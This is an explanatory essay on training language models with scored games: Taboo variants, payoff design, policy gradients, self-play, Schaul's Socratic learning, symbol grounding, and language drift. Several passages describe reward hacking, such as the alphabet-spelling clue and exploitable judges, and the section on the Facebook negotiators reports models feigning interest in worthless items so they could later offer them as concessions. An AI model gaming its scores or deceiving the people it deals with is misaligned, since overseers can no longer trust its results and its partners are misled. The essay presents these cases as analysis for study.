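# Training language models through scored interaction games: design, strengths and failure modes

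## What a scored language game is and how a model learns from one

A large language model gets most of its ability from predicting text that people wrote. In a later stage, usually called post-training, developers change how the model behaves by giving it worked answers to imitate, people's preferences between two replies, or checks on whether its answers to maths problems are right. People have to write those answers, state the preferences or set the problems, and a scored language game removes most of that work. Copies of a model talk to each other under fixed rules, a program or a reader scores each copy at the end, and a training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kind of talk more likely. This process repeats until the computing budget runs out.

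*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, defines a language game as a protocol plus a scoring function. The protocol is a set of rules, expressible in code, for one or more players who read and write language. The scoring function gives each player a single number when the game ends (Schaul assumes that every game does end). The term comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that words get their meaning from the activities people use them in, but the scoring is Schaul's addition. Debate, negotiation and role-play all fit the definition, and so does a person rating a chatbot's reply. Schaul's larger aim is a closed system that keeps improving by playing many such games.

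### What the designer has to fix

In the party game Taboo, for example, one player describes a secret word without saying it, and the other guesses. *Playpen* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) presents a training environment built from games like this one and includes a round between two people. The describer's card has the word *ugly* and bans three related words: *displeasing*, *despicable* and *unattractive*. The describer begins with "something that is not pleasing to the eye", and the guesser says "eyesore". The describer explains that the word has more to do with the quality of a person or thing than with a nuisance. The guesser says "ugly", and they win.

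People work out the details of such a game as they play, but two models need them all in advance, starting with the roles and what each role can see. The game doesn't work if both players can read the card. Horst and colleagues put a program called a game master between the players. It prompts each one separately and relays only what that player should see, so neither reads the other's raw output. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (2025), a paper on the benchmark these games come from, shows the instructions for this same card. The describer receives the word and the banned terms and must open with "CLUE:". The guesser is told only that another player is describing something, and must reply with "GUESS:" and one word.

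The game also needs a turn order (here one guess per clue) and an ending, which comes with a right guess, a broken rule, or no tries left. Small models often fail to follow these rules. Before any training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Horst and colleagues used got through only 58.5 per cent of its games without breaking the rules. A fair part of what early training rewards is therefore just following the format. The remaining parts of the design are the scoring function and the choice of the other player.

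### The same games under different scores

We will call the round above the two-clue game and add two invented rounds with the same card and a limit of three guesses. In the first, the essay game, the describer writes some graceful sentences on how taste in faces and buildings shifts over the centuries. The guesser tries "beauty", "fashion" and "style" and runs out of guesses. In the second, the spelling game, the describer's clue is "letters 21, 7, 12 and 25 of the alphabet", and the guesser says "ugly" at once.

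A shared-payoff score gives both players 1 if the guesser names the word and the clues contain no banned word, and 0 otherwise. In a zero-sum score, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the guesser gets +1 and the describer −1 for a right guess, and the signs swap for a failure. A judge is a model or person who reads the transcript and decides the score, for example by marking each player from 0 to 1 for good play. The judge's marks below are made up, but a judge who favors polished writing could easily give them.

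| Game | Shared payoff (describer, guesser) | Zero-sum (describer, guesser) | Judge (describer, guesser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-clue game | 1, 1 | −1, +1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Essay game | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0.9, 0.6 |
| Spelling game | 1, 1 | −1, +1 | 0.1, 0.5 |

The shared payoff rewards getting the word across by any route the program fails to notice, including the alphabet trick. This judge sees through the trick, and then ranks a describer who failed above one who succeeded. The zero-sum score rewards a describer for being no help at all. (If the winner got 1 and the loser 0, the scores would add up to 1 every time. That makes the game constant-sum, and the incentives are those of a zero-sum game, because adding the same amount to every score changes nobody's preferences.)

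Shared payoff and zero-sum are two ends of one scale. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, show this with a bargaining game in which two players divide some books, hats and balls. Let $X$ be what the first player's share is worth to that player, and $Y$ what the second player's share is worth to the second. The first player's score is

$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

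and the second player's is the mirror image. With $\lambda = 1$ both want the largest total, with $\lambda = 0$ each looks after itself, and with $\lambda = -1$ the game is zero-sum. The rules of play stay exactly as they were.

Setting the dial to −1 makes the word game zero-sum and largely ruins it. The describer does best by giving clues that carry no information, so a sensible guesser ignores them. Liao and colleagues cite the general result that communication is useless between fully rational players in a two-player zero-sum game. A competitive word game has to give the describer some reason to offer clues related to the word, which means changing the protocol as well as the reward.

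*Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019) uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. The player who knows the word becomes an attacker and tries to lure the other player, the defender, into saying it by accident. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it first. The attacker has to steer the conversation close to the word without raising suspicion, while the defender has to infer the intentions behind harmless-looking remarks. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on this game and gives the defender +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

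Small changes to how the game ends also matter. Under the 2019 rules, a defender has one chance to name the word. A wrong guess only uses up that chance, and a defender who has not guessed when the turns run out must do so then. Under the rules in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), a wrong guess loses the game, and running out of turns is a tie with no forced guess. A cautious defender can therefore play for a tie under the 2024 rules by saying little until the turns run out.

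### Grounded scores and reward hacking

A *grounded score* depends on something outside the players' talk, such as the rules of a game or the result of running a program or proof checker. A score computed from the card with *ugly* on it is grounded because the card existed before either player wrote anything, and nothing they write can change it. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call checks by program the clearest kind of grounded signal, with unit tests for code as the standard case. A judge's mark is not grounded in this sense, because the judge bases it on what the players wrote.

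Nor is an *agreement score*, which rewards an answer for matching the model's other answers. If ten copies of the guesser see the first clue and seven say "eyesore", the score rewards "eyesore". Ren and colleagues warn that agreement is only a proxy for being right, and that a model with a consistent bias can make its own error worse this way.

Philosophers and linguists use "grounded" for something else, the connection between words and the world that gives words their meaning. Some of them think a speaker needs senses, or interaction with other speakers, to make that connection. Schaul leans towards the view that language by itself may be enough for thought. Either kind of grounding can easily occur without the other. Two models could settle on "blick" as the clue for *ugly* and earn a fully grounded score, even though the word means nothing to anyone else. If two people argued in meaningful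 English before a gullible judge, their scores would be ungrounded. Training doesn't require an answer to the question about meaning, so from here on "grounded" describes scores.

A grounded score can still be a poor one. In the spelling game, both players earned full marks without describing anything. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score without improving at what the designer meant it to measure. The designer can ban letter numbers, but the describer may then turn to rhymes or to the French for *ugly*, and somebody has to decide whether those count. In the 2019 paper, a judge system makes such decisions. It checks whether each sentence is grammatical and relevant to the conversation, and whether the defender has said the word (the paper discusses "bananas" as a form of "banana"). Many language games combine grounded checks, such as matching a string against a card, with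 judgments that need a reader, such as whether a remark is relevant, and a player can learn what the reader accepts.

Ren and colleagues think language models are more prone to reward hacking than older game-playing programs, because the test is often itself a piece of language that the model can influence. Further training doesn't fix this because, as Schaul points out, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and score) can use feedback to correct behaviour but can't correct the feedback itself.

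### From a score to a changed model

The model in training is called the *policy*, because for these purposes it is a rule for choosing the next message given everything the player has seen so far. Training repeats a short cycle. The policy plays a batch of games, the scoring function produces the numbers, and the algorithm subtracts from each score a *baseline*, the score it would have expected anyway. Messages from games that beat the baseline become more probable, and messages from games that fell short become less so. In symbols:

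$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \big(R(\tau) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and $J(\theta)$ is the average score a player with those parameters would get. A transcript is $\tau$, and $p_\theta$ is the distribution of transcripts when the current model plays. The player's final score is $R(\tau)$, and the baseline is $b$. At turn $t$ the player has seen $s_t$ and writes $a_t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to that message. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken in practice over the games in the batch. The algorithm then takes a small step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha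 \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ sets the step size.

This is the *policy gradient*, in the form called REINFORCE. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full derivation. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of each message the player wrote and each reply the game gave. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the game's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$. The gradient can therefore be estimated without knowing how the score depends on the words. The score can come from a card, a compiler or a human referee, as long as it is a number.

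In self-play, the other player's messages also depend on $\theta$, because the same model writes them. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by multiplying the terms for each seat's messages by that seat's own score, then adding up the terms for both seats. It also keeps a separate baseline for each role.

The baseline $b$ reduces noise in the update without changing its average direction. The probabilities of all possible messages sum to 1, so pushing them all up by the same factor cancels out, and the expected contribution of $b$ is exactly zero. If three games score 10, 9 and 10, an algorithm with no baseline makes the messages from all three more likely, and it needs a great many games to pick out the 9 as the weak one.

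The three word games show the arithmetic. Use the average of the batch as the baseline and look at the describer. Under the shared payoff the average is 2/3, so the two-clue game gets +1/3, the essay game −2/3 and the spelling game +1/3. Honest description and the alphabet trick receive an identical push. Under the zero-sum score the essay game gets +4/3 and the other two −2/3 each, so the describer learns to be useless. Under the judge the numbers are +0.2, +0.3 and −0.5, and the largest encouragement goes to the eloquent failure. (Strictly, a game's own score should stay out of its own baseline if the estimate is to be exactly unbiased. With three games, leaving it out multiplies all of these numbers by 3/2 and changes nothing else.)

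### How little one number carries

In the two-clue game under the shared payoff, the guesser wrote "eyesore" and then "ugly". The +1/3 multiplies both, so "eyesore" becomes more likely even though it was wrong. Only averaging over many games can correct this, because in some of them "eyesore" comes first and the pair still fails. This difficulty is usually called *credit assignment*. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes it as working out how to share credit and blame among all the steps that led to a final reward.

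Working out which parts of an output deserve credit for the score gets harder as the output gets longer. A message is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the simplest methods give each token the same credit. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, calls this crude but workable for short outputs. An answer to a school maths problem is about 500 tokens long. A model that works through a task with tools may take anything from 10 to over 100 turns and several hundred thousand tokens, so one bad move at turn 3 can lead to dozens of good later moves receiving the same penalty.

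Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* roughly estimates how much information a model gets from training. Imitating a text arguably provides some information at every token, while a scored episode provides a more or less fixed amount however long it is, perhaps a single bit for right or wrong. By that estimate, one of the company's maths experiments, with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each, gave the model about 320,000 bits. In the experiments, training a small add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole 8-billion-parameter model, which fits the estimate.

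*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) objects to the bit-counting argument because the policy gradient does better in practice than training the model to imitate its winning transcripts word for word. If only the number of bits mattered, imitation should easily do better.

The results of Horst and colleagues support the same conclusion, at least for games the model had not practised. They trained one copy of the Llama model to imitate successful transcripts and another with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares the model's scores across eight plays of each game. On new rounds of the practised games, imitation raised the benchmark score from 19.4 to 40.1, and GRPO raised it only to 24.9. On unfamiliar games, imitation lowered the score from 24.6 to 22.5, while GRPO raised it to 33.9.

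The transcripts for imitation came from many other models, so this is not a clean test of the blog post's claim. The cause of the difference is also unclear. Imitation's lack of failed examples does not seem to explain it, because training on pairs of good and bad transcripts after the imitation stage led to even worse results on the unfamiliar games.

### Playing against oneself

The most readily available partner for a model is another copy of itself, and training in which copies of one model fill the different roles is called *self-play*. The method long predates language models. Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon started from random play, chose the moves for both sides and learned from who won. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces matched an earlier program trained on expert games, and later versions with some hand-built features came close to the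 best human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions. It then improved by policy gradient, with a final reward of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, by playing opponents drawn at random from its own earlier versions. The improved network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the network trained only to imitate people. Opponents were drawn at random to keep the network from overfitting to one of them, a danger Tesauro had described. A program that plays only itself may see a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works well enough against a player with the same faults. Tesauro thought the dice had helped TD-Gammon avoid this.

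A Go player chooses among roughly 250 legal moves, but a describer can write any sentence, which Horst and colleagues note makes the tree of possible games infinite. A model can't learn such a game by starting from random play, because random strings of words would never get *ugly* across. Every score would be 0, and subtracting a baseline of 0 would leave the model nothing to learn from. The model must therefore be able to play a little before this training begins. In preliminary runs of their bargaining game, Liao and colleagues found that two openly available models of the day earned too few points in the first round of self-play to improve from it.

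Self-play also has less theoretical support when the players share a payoff. In certain two-player zero-sum games, self-play provably reaches an optimal strategy, given a large enough model and enough compute. No opponent can beat such a strategy on average, even one the model has never faced. Progress has to be measured against an outside opponent, because two copies of a model always average zero against each other. Self-play has no comparable guarantee in games with a shared payoff. Two copies of a model playing describer and guesser might come to treat any clue about the weather as a sign for *ugly*. They would score 1 every time they played together, but a person who took over as guesser would not understand the clues.

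## A proposal to learn from many games in a closed system

Schaul defines language games as part of a larger argument about how far a model could improve without new input from outside. In Schaul's thought experiment, Socrates and his disciples deliberate undisturbed for thousands of years, without going out to observe anything. Schaul expects such a circle could produce a great deal of knowledge, and proposes language games as a way to get something similar from language models.

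### The closed system and its observer

The argument starts from a *closed system*, one with no inputs and no outputs. An agent inside the system, here a language model, reads text that the rest of the system produces and writes text back. An observer outside the system wants the agent to improve at something and measures whether it does. The observer can watch the agent at work or test a copy of it, but can't pass the results back in. If the agent starts writing elegant nonsense, the observer will notice but can't tell the agent.

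The agent has to learn from *proxies* instead, stand-ins inside the system for the observer's judgement, such as a reward function or a critic. The designer has to get these right before the system closes. Schaul uses "self-improvement" for cases where the agent's performance rises and its own output shapes what it learns from next. *Socratic learning* is self-improvement in which that output is language and returns to the agent as input.

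### What learning needs

Schaul sets three conditions, on feedback, coverage and scale. The feedback has to be aligned, meaning it rewards what the observer would favour, and it has to stay aligned as the agent changes. It also has to be informative, so a score that is infrequent, late or very noisy may not be enough.

*Coverage* is the range of situations and behaviour the model trains on. An agent that makes its own training data can stop producing some kind of text and then never learn anything more about it. Aligned feedback doesn't prevent this. Even if a critic always ranked an honest Taboo clue above the alphabet trick, a describer that only tried letter numbers would never produce an honest clue for the critic to rank.

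Scale means enough computing power and a large enough model. Schaul mostly sets this condition aside, reasoning that computing power may keep growing and that fairly simple reinforcement learning has solved very hard problems at a large enough scale.

The paper is inconsistent about what the conditions establish. Its abstract says an agent can master any desired capability if all three hold, which would make them sufficient. The section that defends them calls them necessary and mostly describes what goes wrong when one is missing. The further claim that they lead to mastery relies on the track record of reinforcement learning at scale, much of which comes from games like backgammon and Go, where the rules determine who won. The conditions have still held up well as a list of things to check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls them the field's "implicit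 design checklist".

In Schaul's view, none of the current ways of training language models meets the feedback condition. Next-token prediction has a grounded score, because the document supplies the correct next word. But predicting text well is only loosely related to what people want from a model, and the method can't extrapolate beyond the text it has. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but collecting them means opening the system. Developers can train a reward model to imitate those preferences and put it inside the system, but the agent can then exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model is also weakest on output unlike its training data, which is the kind of output an improving agent is supposed to produce.

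### Many narrow games and a critic to choose among them

Schaul proposes that the agent play a great many narrow games, each with its own scoring function, instead of relying on one score for everything. Nobody knows how to write a score for using language well in general, but it is fairly easy to write a decent one for a game like Taboo. A *meta-game* schedules which games the agent plays and learns from. The variety of games is also meant to provide coverage.

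No single game then has to match the observer's wishes exactly. A *meta-critic* judges whether each game does more good than harm overall, and it can do so after the agent has played for a while. Schaul points out that it may be much easier to notice strange behaviour after it appears than to design a game that rules it out. Suppose a describer spends a tenth of its Taboo rounds spelling out letter numbers and the rest describing things properly. A sensible meta-critic might well keep the game despite this loophole.

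Schaul also claims that any way of generating data through interaction, with feedback that can be computed in practice, is a language game. This is true "almost tautologically", as Schaul says, because any process in which agents exchange text and receive a score fits the definition. That includes a game scored by coin toss and an essay contest whose judge notices only polish. The claim doesn't establish whether an aligned game exists for a given skill, whether anyone could recognise it, or whether practice at narrow games improves anything else. The gain that Horst and colleagues measured on unfamiliar games is a modest sign that such practice can help more broadly.

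### A system that proves theorems

Schaul's worked example is an imaginary system for mathematics. It contains an agent that reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs, a proof checker such as Lean, and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The agent gets +1 each time the checker accepts a new proof of a statement in the collection. The agent can also add lemmas, smaller results that may help with later proofs, to a second collection that starts empty. Over time it may learn to break hard theorems into pieces and write reusable lemmas, and so prove a growing share of the first collection. The observer cares only whether the system has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open when Schaul wrote. When a proof appears, the observer stops the system.

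According to a footnote, mathematics avoids most of the challenge of feedback. The checker gives a grounded score, and nothing comparable exists for giving advice. Even in mathematics, the score is only a loose proxy for what the observer wants. If the Riemann hypothesis is in the collection, proving it earns the same +1 as proving an easy exercise. A lemma earns nothing until a later proof uses it, so the agent could spend a very long time on easy theorems without getting closer to the observer's goal. Still, the example shows that a closed system can provide valid feedback indefinitely in at least one subject.

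### Agents that pick or write their own games

Schaul also considers letting the agent choose which game to play and when to switch, and letting it write new games, since the rules can be code. It might start with small variations on existing games, then combine them, and eventually invent games from scratch. The coverage problem recurs here, because the agent could write many versions of Taboo and nothing else.

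The larger game of choosing and writing games also has a feedback problem, since Schaul admits that it has no well-defined score like those of the games inside it. One candidate is learning progress, or how fast the agent improves at a game, but Schaul leaves open whether that would be enough. An agent could write a game about memorising arbitrary codes and make steady progress at a useless skill. The GameSmith project has since tried training on games that a model wrote. Some evidence from models that set their own exercises is discouraging. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 15 rounds of one such method on maths problems, with an agreement score for the answers, and accuracy peaked in round 4.

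### Does the meta-critic only move the problem up a level?

The meta-critic has to recognise what the observer wants, which was the original difficulty. Whether having many games makes this easier depends on how their faults are related. Suppose a system has a hundred word games, each with a different loophole, so that letter numbers work in one, rhymes in another and French in a third. A trick that works in one game fails in the other ninety-nine, and only honest description works in all of them, so the meta-critic has little to do. If instead a single judge that favours polished prose scores all hundred games, polish raises the score in every game, and adding more games of the same kind strengthens the habit. The meta-critic will catch it only if its own standard is independent of the judge's.

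Judging less often gives the scheme some protection. A policy may get millions of scores and can slowly learn from them what the scorer accepts, but the meta-critic gives only one verdict per game, so the policy has far fewer chances to learn what it accepts. This protection weakens once the agent writes the games, because the agent can then learn which kinds of game the meta-critic approves.

Schaul also suggests that a set of test tasks could stand in for the observer's interests and guide the choice of games. This is probably the most practical version of the proposal. The system could play a game for a week, check its results on the test tasks, and drop the game if they have got worse. But the tasks are a fixed sample of the observer's judgement, taken before the system closed. After enough rounds of selection, the remaining games may help with these tasks and little else.

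*What the Heck is Tom Schaul's SOCRATIC LEARNING Even Talking About?*, a machine-translated blog post, puts the objection more rudely, comparing the proposal to flying by stepping on one's own feet in turn. The post argues that if its author could tell whether a model was developing in the right direction, ordinary repeated training would do, without Socrates. That goes a bit too far, since a person can often recognise a bad result without knowing how to avoid it, but the post is right that judging the model's progress is the hard part. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, describes a proof that the accuracy of the verifier limits how far this kind of training can go. It also cites experiments in which models that supervised themselves levelled off below models with access to correct answers.

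Several groups have tried to get around the limit by training the evaluator along with the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* counts at least five versions from 2026, and leaves open whether they escape the circle or the new evaluator "merely gives it a second story". The survey's most hopeful case is A-Evolve-Training, an automated system that ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks with no person involved. Partway through, the score it used for development kept reaching new highs while results on an external target stayed flat. The system detected this and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate model. This is roughly what a meta-critic should do, but the system could do it only because it had an external target. In Schaul's closed system, only the observer has such a target, and the observer isn't allowed to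 share it.

### What a closed system can find out

A sealed system can't learn who wins next year's election, however long its copies debate the question. They may well come to agree on a name, and an agreement score would reward them for it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, state the general limit with a standard result called the data-processing inequality:

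$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

Here $M$ is something unknown about the world, $D$ is the data the system holds, $B$ is its background knowledge and $Y$ is whatever it produces from them. The quantity $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Thinking about the data can't reveal more about $M$ than the data and background knowledge already contain.

This is less restrictive than it looks, because a system can hold information without being able to use it. Zenil and colleagues give the example of a list of $n$ entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 in an unknown place. The whole list gives away the position, but someone who has read only $b$ entries has, on average,

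$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-b}{n}\log_2(n-b)$$

bits of information about it. With 1,024 entries, reading half of them yields 5.5 bits and reading them all yields 10. The list never changed, and the reader just did more work. Factoring a large number is similar, because the answer follows from the number and may still take a great deal of computing to find. So does the theorem prover's work, since its theorems follow from axioms it has held from the start.

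Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) go further in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, where they argue that computation can create information for a learner with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned from the rules of a game with no human examples. A short program can state the rules and the training method, so by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond that program, even though the network plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues define *epiplexity* as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from some data.

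They tested the idea on rows of cells that are on or off and change step by step, each according to its own state and that of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under one rule the pattern was simple, and the models learned it quickly. Under a second rule the result looked random, and they found no structure to learn. Under a third they improved slowly and picked up a lot of structure. The three rules are about equally short and cost the same to run. For language games, this suggests that a short protocol can give a model plenty to learn, but also that many protocols won't. (Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for any particular task.)

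The process still needs a signal to direct it, and scores from a game can provide one. Zenil and colleagues show that a model trained only to imitate its own output cannot improve, because it already imitates that output as well as possible. In practice, the model gets worse. In a simple version of the process, where each generation learns only from a sample of $N$ outputs of the previous one, the model loses on average a fraction $1/N$ of its remaining diversity per generation.

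Zenil and colleagues claim in their title that self-improvement is "not near" without further ingredients. Much of their apparent disagreement with Schaul comes from the word "closed". Schaul calls a system closed when nothing enters it, even if it contains a proof checker. Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed when the same family of models supplies the examples, the targets and the judgement, with no independent check. By that definition neither chess self-play nor Schaul's theorem prover is closed, and they accept that both can improve. They are more doubtful about improvement across many subjects, where the evaluator has to improve too. For example, a scientist studying an unfamiliar process has to decide what to measure and which instruments to build, and no fixed score covers those decisions.

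A system that is open a little may need surprisingly little from outside. In a simplified model, Zenil and colleagues let $P$ be the true distribution of some data, let $Q_t$ be the model's version of it at step $t$, and mix in a share $\alpha_t$ of the truth each time:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the original error shrinks to zero, even though the outside share does too. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains permanently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* credits Zenil with the stronger claim that training degenerates whenever the outside share fades to zero, but Zenil and colleagues now reject it. The calculation ignores sampling noise, and a real model is far more complicated. According to the survey, nobody has worked out how much outside information a practical system needs.

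### Letting people into the games

The most direct extension of Schaul's proposal drops the closed system. In *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025) warn of a "data reproduction trap", in which a model keeps retraining on the kind of text it has already mastered. They propose games in which agents swap roles, such as teacher and student, several rewards apply at once, and the rules keep changing. Billions of people would eventually take part, correcting one another's work as Wikipedia's editors do. They would also bring in new facts, which a closed system could not do however many copies of the model it ran.

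The formal part of the paper supports less than Wen and colleagues want it to. They define escape from the trap as an average change between successive rounds of training data that stays above some threshold. A model could meet that standard by alternating forever between two unrelated kinds of text, or by drifting steadily into gibberish. The definition measures novelty, so it needs something like Schaul's aligned feedback to determine whether the change is progress. Wen and colleagues also rate language games above every other way of producing data, but the ratings are their own judgement and no training experiment backs them.

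Involving people also gives up part of the original attraction, which was feedback without human labour, and brings back the faults of human feedback. Wen and colleagues warn that users who give quick likes and dislikes tend to reward safe, expected answers. They also expect some "discoveries" to fail when somebody checks them, and fear that a few large companies could control the games.

### Whether words can get their meaning from interaction alone

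Wittgenstein's language games were not closed in Schaul's sense, because they included physical actions. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he used the term for "the whole, consisting of language and the actions into which it is woven". In his best-known example, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. In a closed system of text, a player can respond only with more text. Wittgenstein also didn't think that every game needs a score, and he mentions a child throwing a ball at a wall, where nobody wins or loses. Schaul does keep his idea that language has countless uses and no single essence, which fits a plan to play many games. The theory of training doesn't depend on interpreting Wittgenstein correctly, but his work supports the closed system less than the borrowed term might suggest.

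In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) gave the classic reason to doubt that words alone are enough. If you tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, every definition would lead to more characters you didn't understand. With a first language and some experience of the world, you might eventually decipher it, as people have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad thinks this would be impossible if Chinese were your first language. He proposes that some words must connect directly to the senses, so that a learner can recognize a horse by looking. Other words can then be learned from descriptions, such as "a pony is a small horse".

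*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad criticized only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and that he hoped neural networks would help connect symbols to what they stand for. But a neural network trained only on text raises much the same worry. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts answering in place of one of them. It does well at small talk. But when the other person meets a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

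Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, replies that thinking doesn't require senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and argues that it could still do arithmetic, think that it exists, and wonder what causes its thoughts. It couldn't fully grasp *red* or *loud*, and it probably couldn't think about water or Barack Obama except through a description. If it could also read and write, it could do much more. For example, after reading enough sentences about Obama, it could think about him much as people think about someone they know only from newspapers, because the people who wrote the sentences would connect its thoughts to him. Schaul cites this paper for the idea that language may be enough, but Chalmers only rejects one argument against thought in language models and doesn't argue that they do think.

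According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, researchers remain "deeply divided" over whether these models understand anything. They disagree partly about whether a borrowed connection to the world counts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the models as parasites on text whose meaning people have already secured through experience. Chalmers accepts a similar dependence and thinks it is enough for a word to refer to something. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes instead that words get their meaning because the patterns in which they occur together resemble patterns among things in the world. Some experimental evidence comes from *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which traced how models use information about their surroundings to predict words and found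 the mechanism mostly in the middle layers. A follower of Harnad could answer that a text-only model's surroundings are just more text.

Interaction can create a shared vocabulary. The AI researcher Luc Steels had robots invent names for things by playing guessing games with each other, and *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) discusses his claim that the grounding problem "has been solved". But the robots had cameras, so they relied on senses as well as interaction. Two text-only models that agree to use "blick" for *ugly* also share a convention, and on Chalmers's account "blick" could inherit whatever connection to the world *ugly* got from the people who wrote the training text. A new word that doesn't stand in for an existing one is harder to explain. If Chalmers is right about pure thinkers, players in a sealed system could probably give meaning to a new word for a kind of number or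 for a move in their own game, but it is hard to see how they could do so for a new word for a kind of fruit.

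## Bargaining and description games: when players stop speaking ordinary language

Private words like "blick" turn up in real training runs. When researchers first trained pairs of neural networks on a game's score, the scores rose but the players' English often deteriorated. This movement away from the ordinary meaning or form of a language is called *language drift*. The best-known case comes from the game of dividing books, hats and balls.

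### The Facebook negotiators

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) set up this version of the game at Facebook. Two players see the same five to seven items, and each has private values for them that total 10. They chat, and then each separately records the deal. They may give up after ten turns. Both get 0 if they do, or if their records conflict. The players want different things, but both need a deal to score.

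Lewis and colleagues paid people online to play 5,808 of these negotiations and trained a small neural network to imitate them. The imitator wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then trained a copy by policy gradient, using its points from the deal as the score and a running average as the baseline. They also tried planning, in which the model drafted 10 messages before each turn, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the best average result.

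Against the imitator, the score-trained model won by 7.1 points to 4.2, and by 8.3 to 4.2 with planning. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points without planning, slightly below the imitator's 4.7, because more of the talks broke down. With planning, it averaged 4.6 points and its human partners 4.2, but only 57 per cent of the games ended in a deal, compared with 77 per cent for the imitator. The score-trained models tended to repeat one demand in new words, which worked on the imitator, but many people preferred to walk away with nothing. Some models also feigned interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a "concession".

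Lewis and colleagues at Facebook found that training both players at once "led to divergence from human language". They mention this in a single sentence, give no examples, and don't suggest that the bots had invented a working language, as the popular version of the story claims. They responded by training only one player, against a frozen copy of the imitation-trained model, and adding a step of imitation after every four steps of game training. The models that negotiated with people did so in English, and few of the people seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine. The remaining faults were more ordinary, such as opening a message with "I agree" and then making a counter-offer.

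### Why a private code scores as well as English

The score in such a game depends on what the speaker saw and what the listener did, not on the words used. In a small description game with a hat, a ball and a book, the speaker knows which object is the prize and sends one word. The listener then picks an object, and both score 1 if it is the prize. If the players have swapped the meanings of "hat" and "ball" during training, the speaker says "ball" when the prize is the hat, the listener picks the hat, and both still score 1.

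| Prize | Speaker's word | Trained listener picks | A person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| hat | "ball" | hat | ball |
| ball | "hat" | ball | hat |
| book | "book" | book | book |

The two players score 100 per cent together. With a person as the listener, the same speaker succeeds only when the prize is the book, which is 33 per cent of the time. In bargaining, the same swap could lead a model to ask for the hats when it means the balls. A person may agree, and then the two record conflicting deals and get nothing.

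The general argument takes one line. Let $s(o)$ be the speaker's message about object $o$, and $l(m)$ the listener's choice on reading message $m$. Let $\sigma$ be any reshuffling of the messages, which the speaker applies before sending and the listener undoes on arrival:

$$l\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(s(o)))\big) = l(s(o))$$

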